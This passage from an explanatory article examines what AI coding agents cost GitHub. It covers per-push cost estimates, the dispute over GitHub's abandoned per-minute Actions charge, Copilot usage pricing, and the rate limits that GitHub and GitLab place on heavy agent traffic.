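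The real figure is almost certainly much lower, because GitHub's price has to cover Windows, the Actions service, the time machines spend waiting for work and any profit. GitHub's internal cost is unknown, and Microsoft doesn't have to pay retail prices for its own cloud. But the estimate leaves out the network and the 160 petabytes of storage, and it would double if GitHub counted physical cores instead of virtual ones.

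At September's rate of pushes, $6.4 billion a year comes to about 16 cents per push. The programmer in the example would then account for about $10 a month and the colleague for about $2,800. If the real cost is a small fraction of the $6.4 billion ceiling, both amounts are far too high, but the colleague would still account for 267 times as much as the programmer. A flat subscription can cover the programmer's share much more easily than the colleague's.

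The abandoned Actions charge would have raised far less than the $6.4 billion ceiling. If Actions used about 4 billion minutes a week by September, charging $0.002 for each would bring in roughly $416 million a year, about a fifteenth of that amount. The additional income would have been much smaller, because public projects were exempt and the prices of GitHub's own machines already included the charge.

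### The argument over who should pay

GitHub justified the Actions charge by arguing that some customers were subsidising others. The Actions "control plane" queues jobs, assigns them to machines and tracks the results. GitHub (2025) said that the prices of its own machines had largely covered the cost of these services, which customers using other machines got for free.

Customers answered that they already paid for the machines. SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, complained that GitHub would have charged customers wherever the computing took place.

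GitHub still does work for a job that runs elsewhere, and somebody has to pay for it, but minutes are a poor measure of that work. A one-hour job would have cost 60 times as much as a one-minute job, though GitHub has to queue and assign each only once. GitHub said users regarded a per-minute charge as the fairest option. A charge per job would probably have matched GitHub's costs better, and would also have fallen more heavily on agents that start many short tests.

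GitHub's argument is stronger for Copilot. AI processing costs more when a customer uses more of it, and a fixed price made light users pay for heavy ones. But customers who built their habits around the fixed price had reason to be angry. Jacobs quotes a comment from one who used 21% of a monthly allowance in a day: "I have a feeling I'll be going somewhere else pretty soon."

Open-source maintainers have mostly stayed out of the dispute over charges, because the Actions proposal exempted public projects. GitHub valued the 11.5 billion free minutes those projects used in 2025 at about $184 million, or 1.6 cents a minute. That is presumably what GitHub would have charged, not what the minutes cost it. Ending the exemption would be hard to justify, because a stranger's agent can set off a project's tests by sending a pull request, and the maintainer would have to pay for tests on work they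 hadn't requested.

Agent makers want more capacity from GitHub. Peter Steinberger, who founded the open-source agent project OpenClaw, complained that its developers kept hitting GitHub's API limits and said the system wasn't designed for agents, DonanımHaber reports. His complaint doesn't show whether agent makers would pay for higher limits.

GitHub could charge outside agents more than its own, but that would be hard to reconcile with its claim to serve everyone. Kyle Daigle, its chief operating officer, told Bhatia of The Indian Express that GitHub had always been a home for developers, whatever tools they used. By Daigle's count, 50 million of GitHub's 225 million users use Copilot, so charging more for other companies' agents could affect many of the rest.

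Higher charges could also push large customers towards rivals. DonanımHaber cites earlier reports that OpenAI has considered building its own code host, which it might offer to Codex users. Losing a customer that sends heavy traffic on a few subscriptions might save GitHub money at first, but GitHub would also lose any sales of Copilot credits and Actions minutes to that customer.

Moving to GitLab wouldn't necessarily get such a customer free capacity. GitLab (2026) expected the load on its site to grow several times over during the year and tied its rate limits to customers' subscriptions. The new limits took effect for free accounts on 19 October 2026 and will reach paid plans in January 2027. Programs that don't sign in get 60 requests an hour per IP address. GitLab is also working on a way to sell capacity above the standard limits. Heavy users would then pay for hosting itself, whichever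 company's agents they run.
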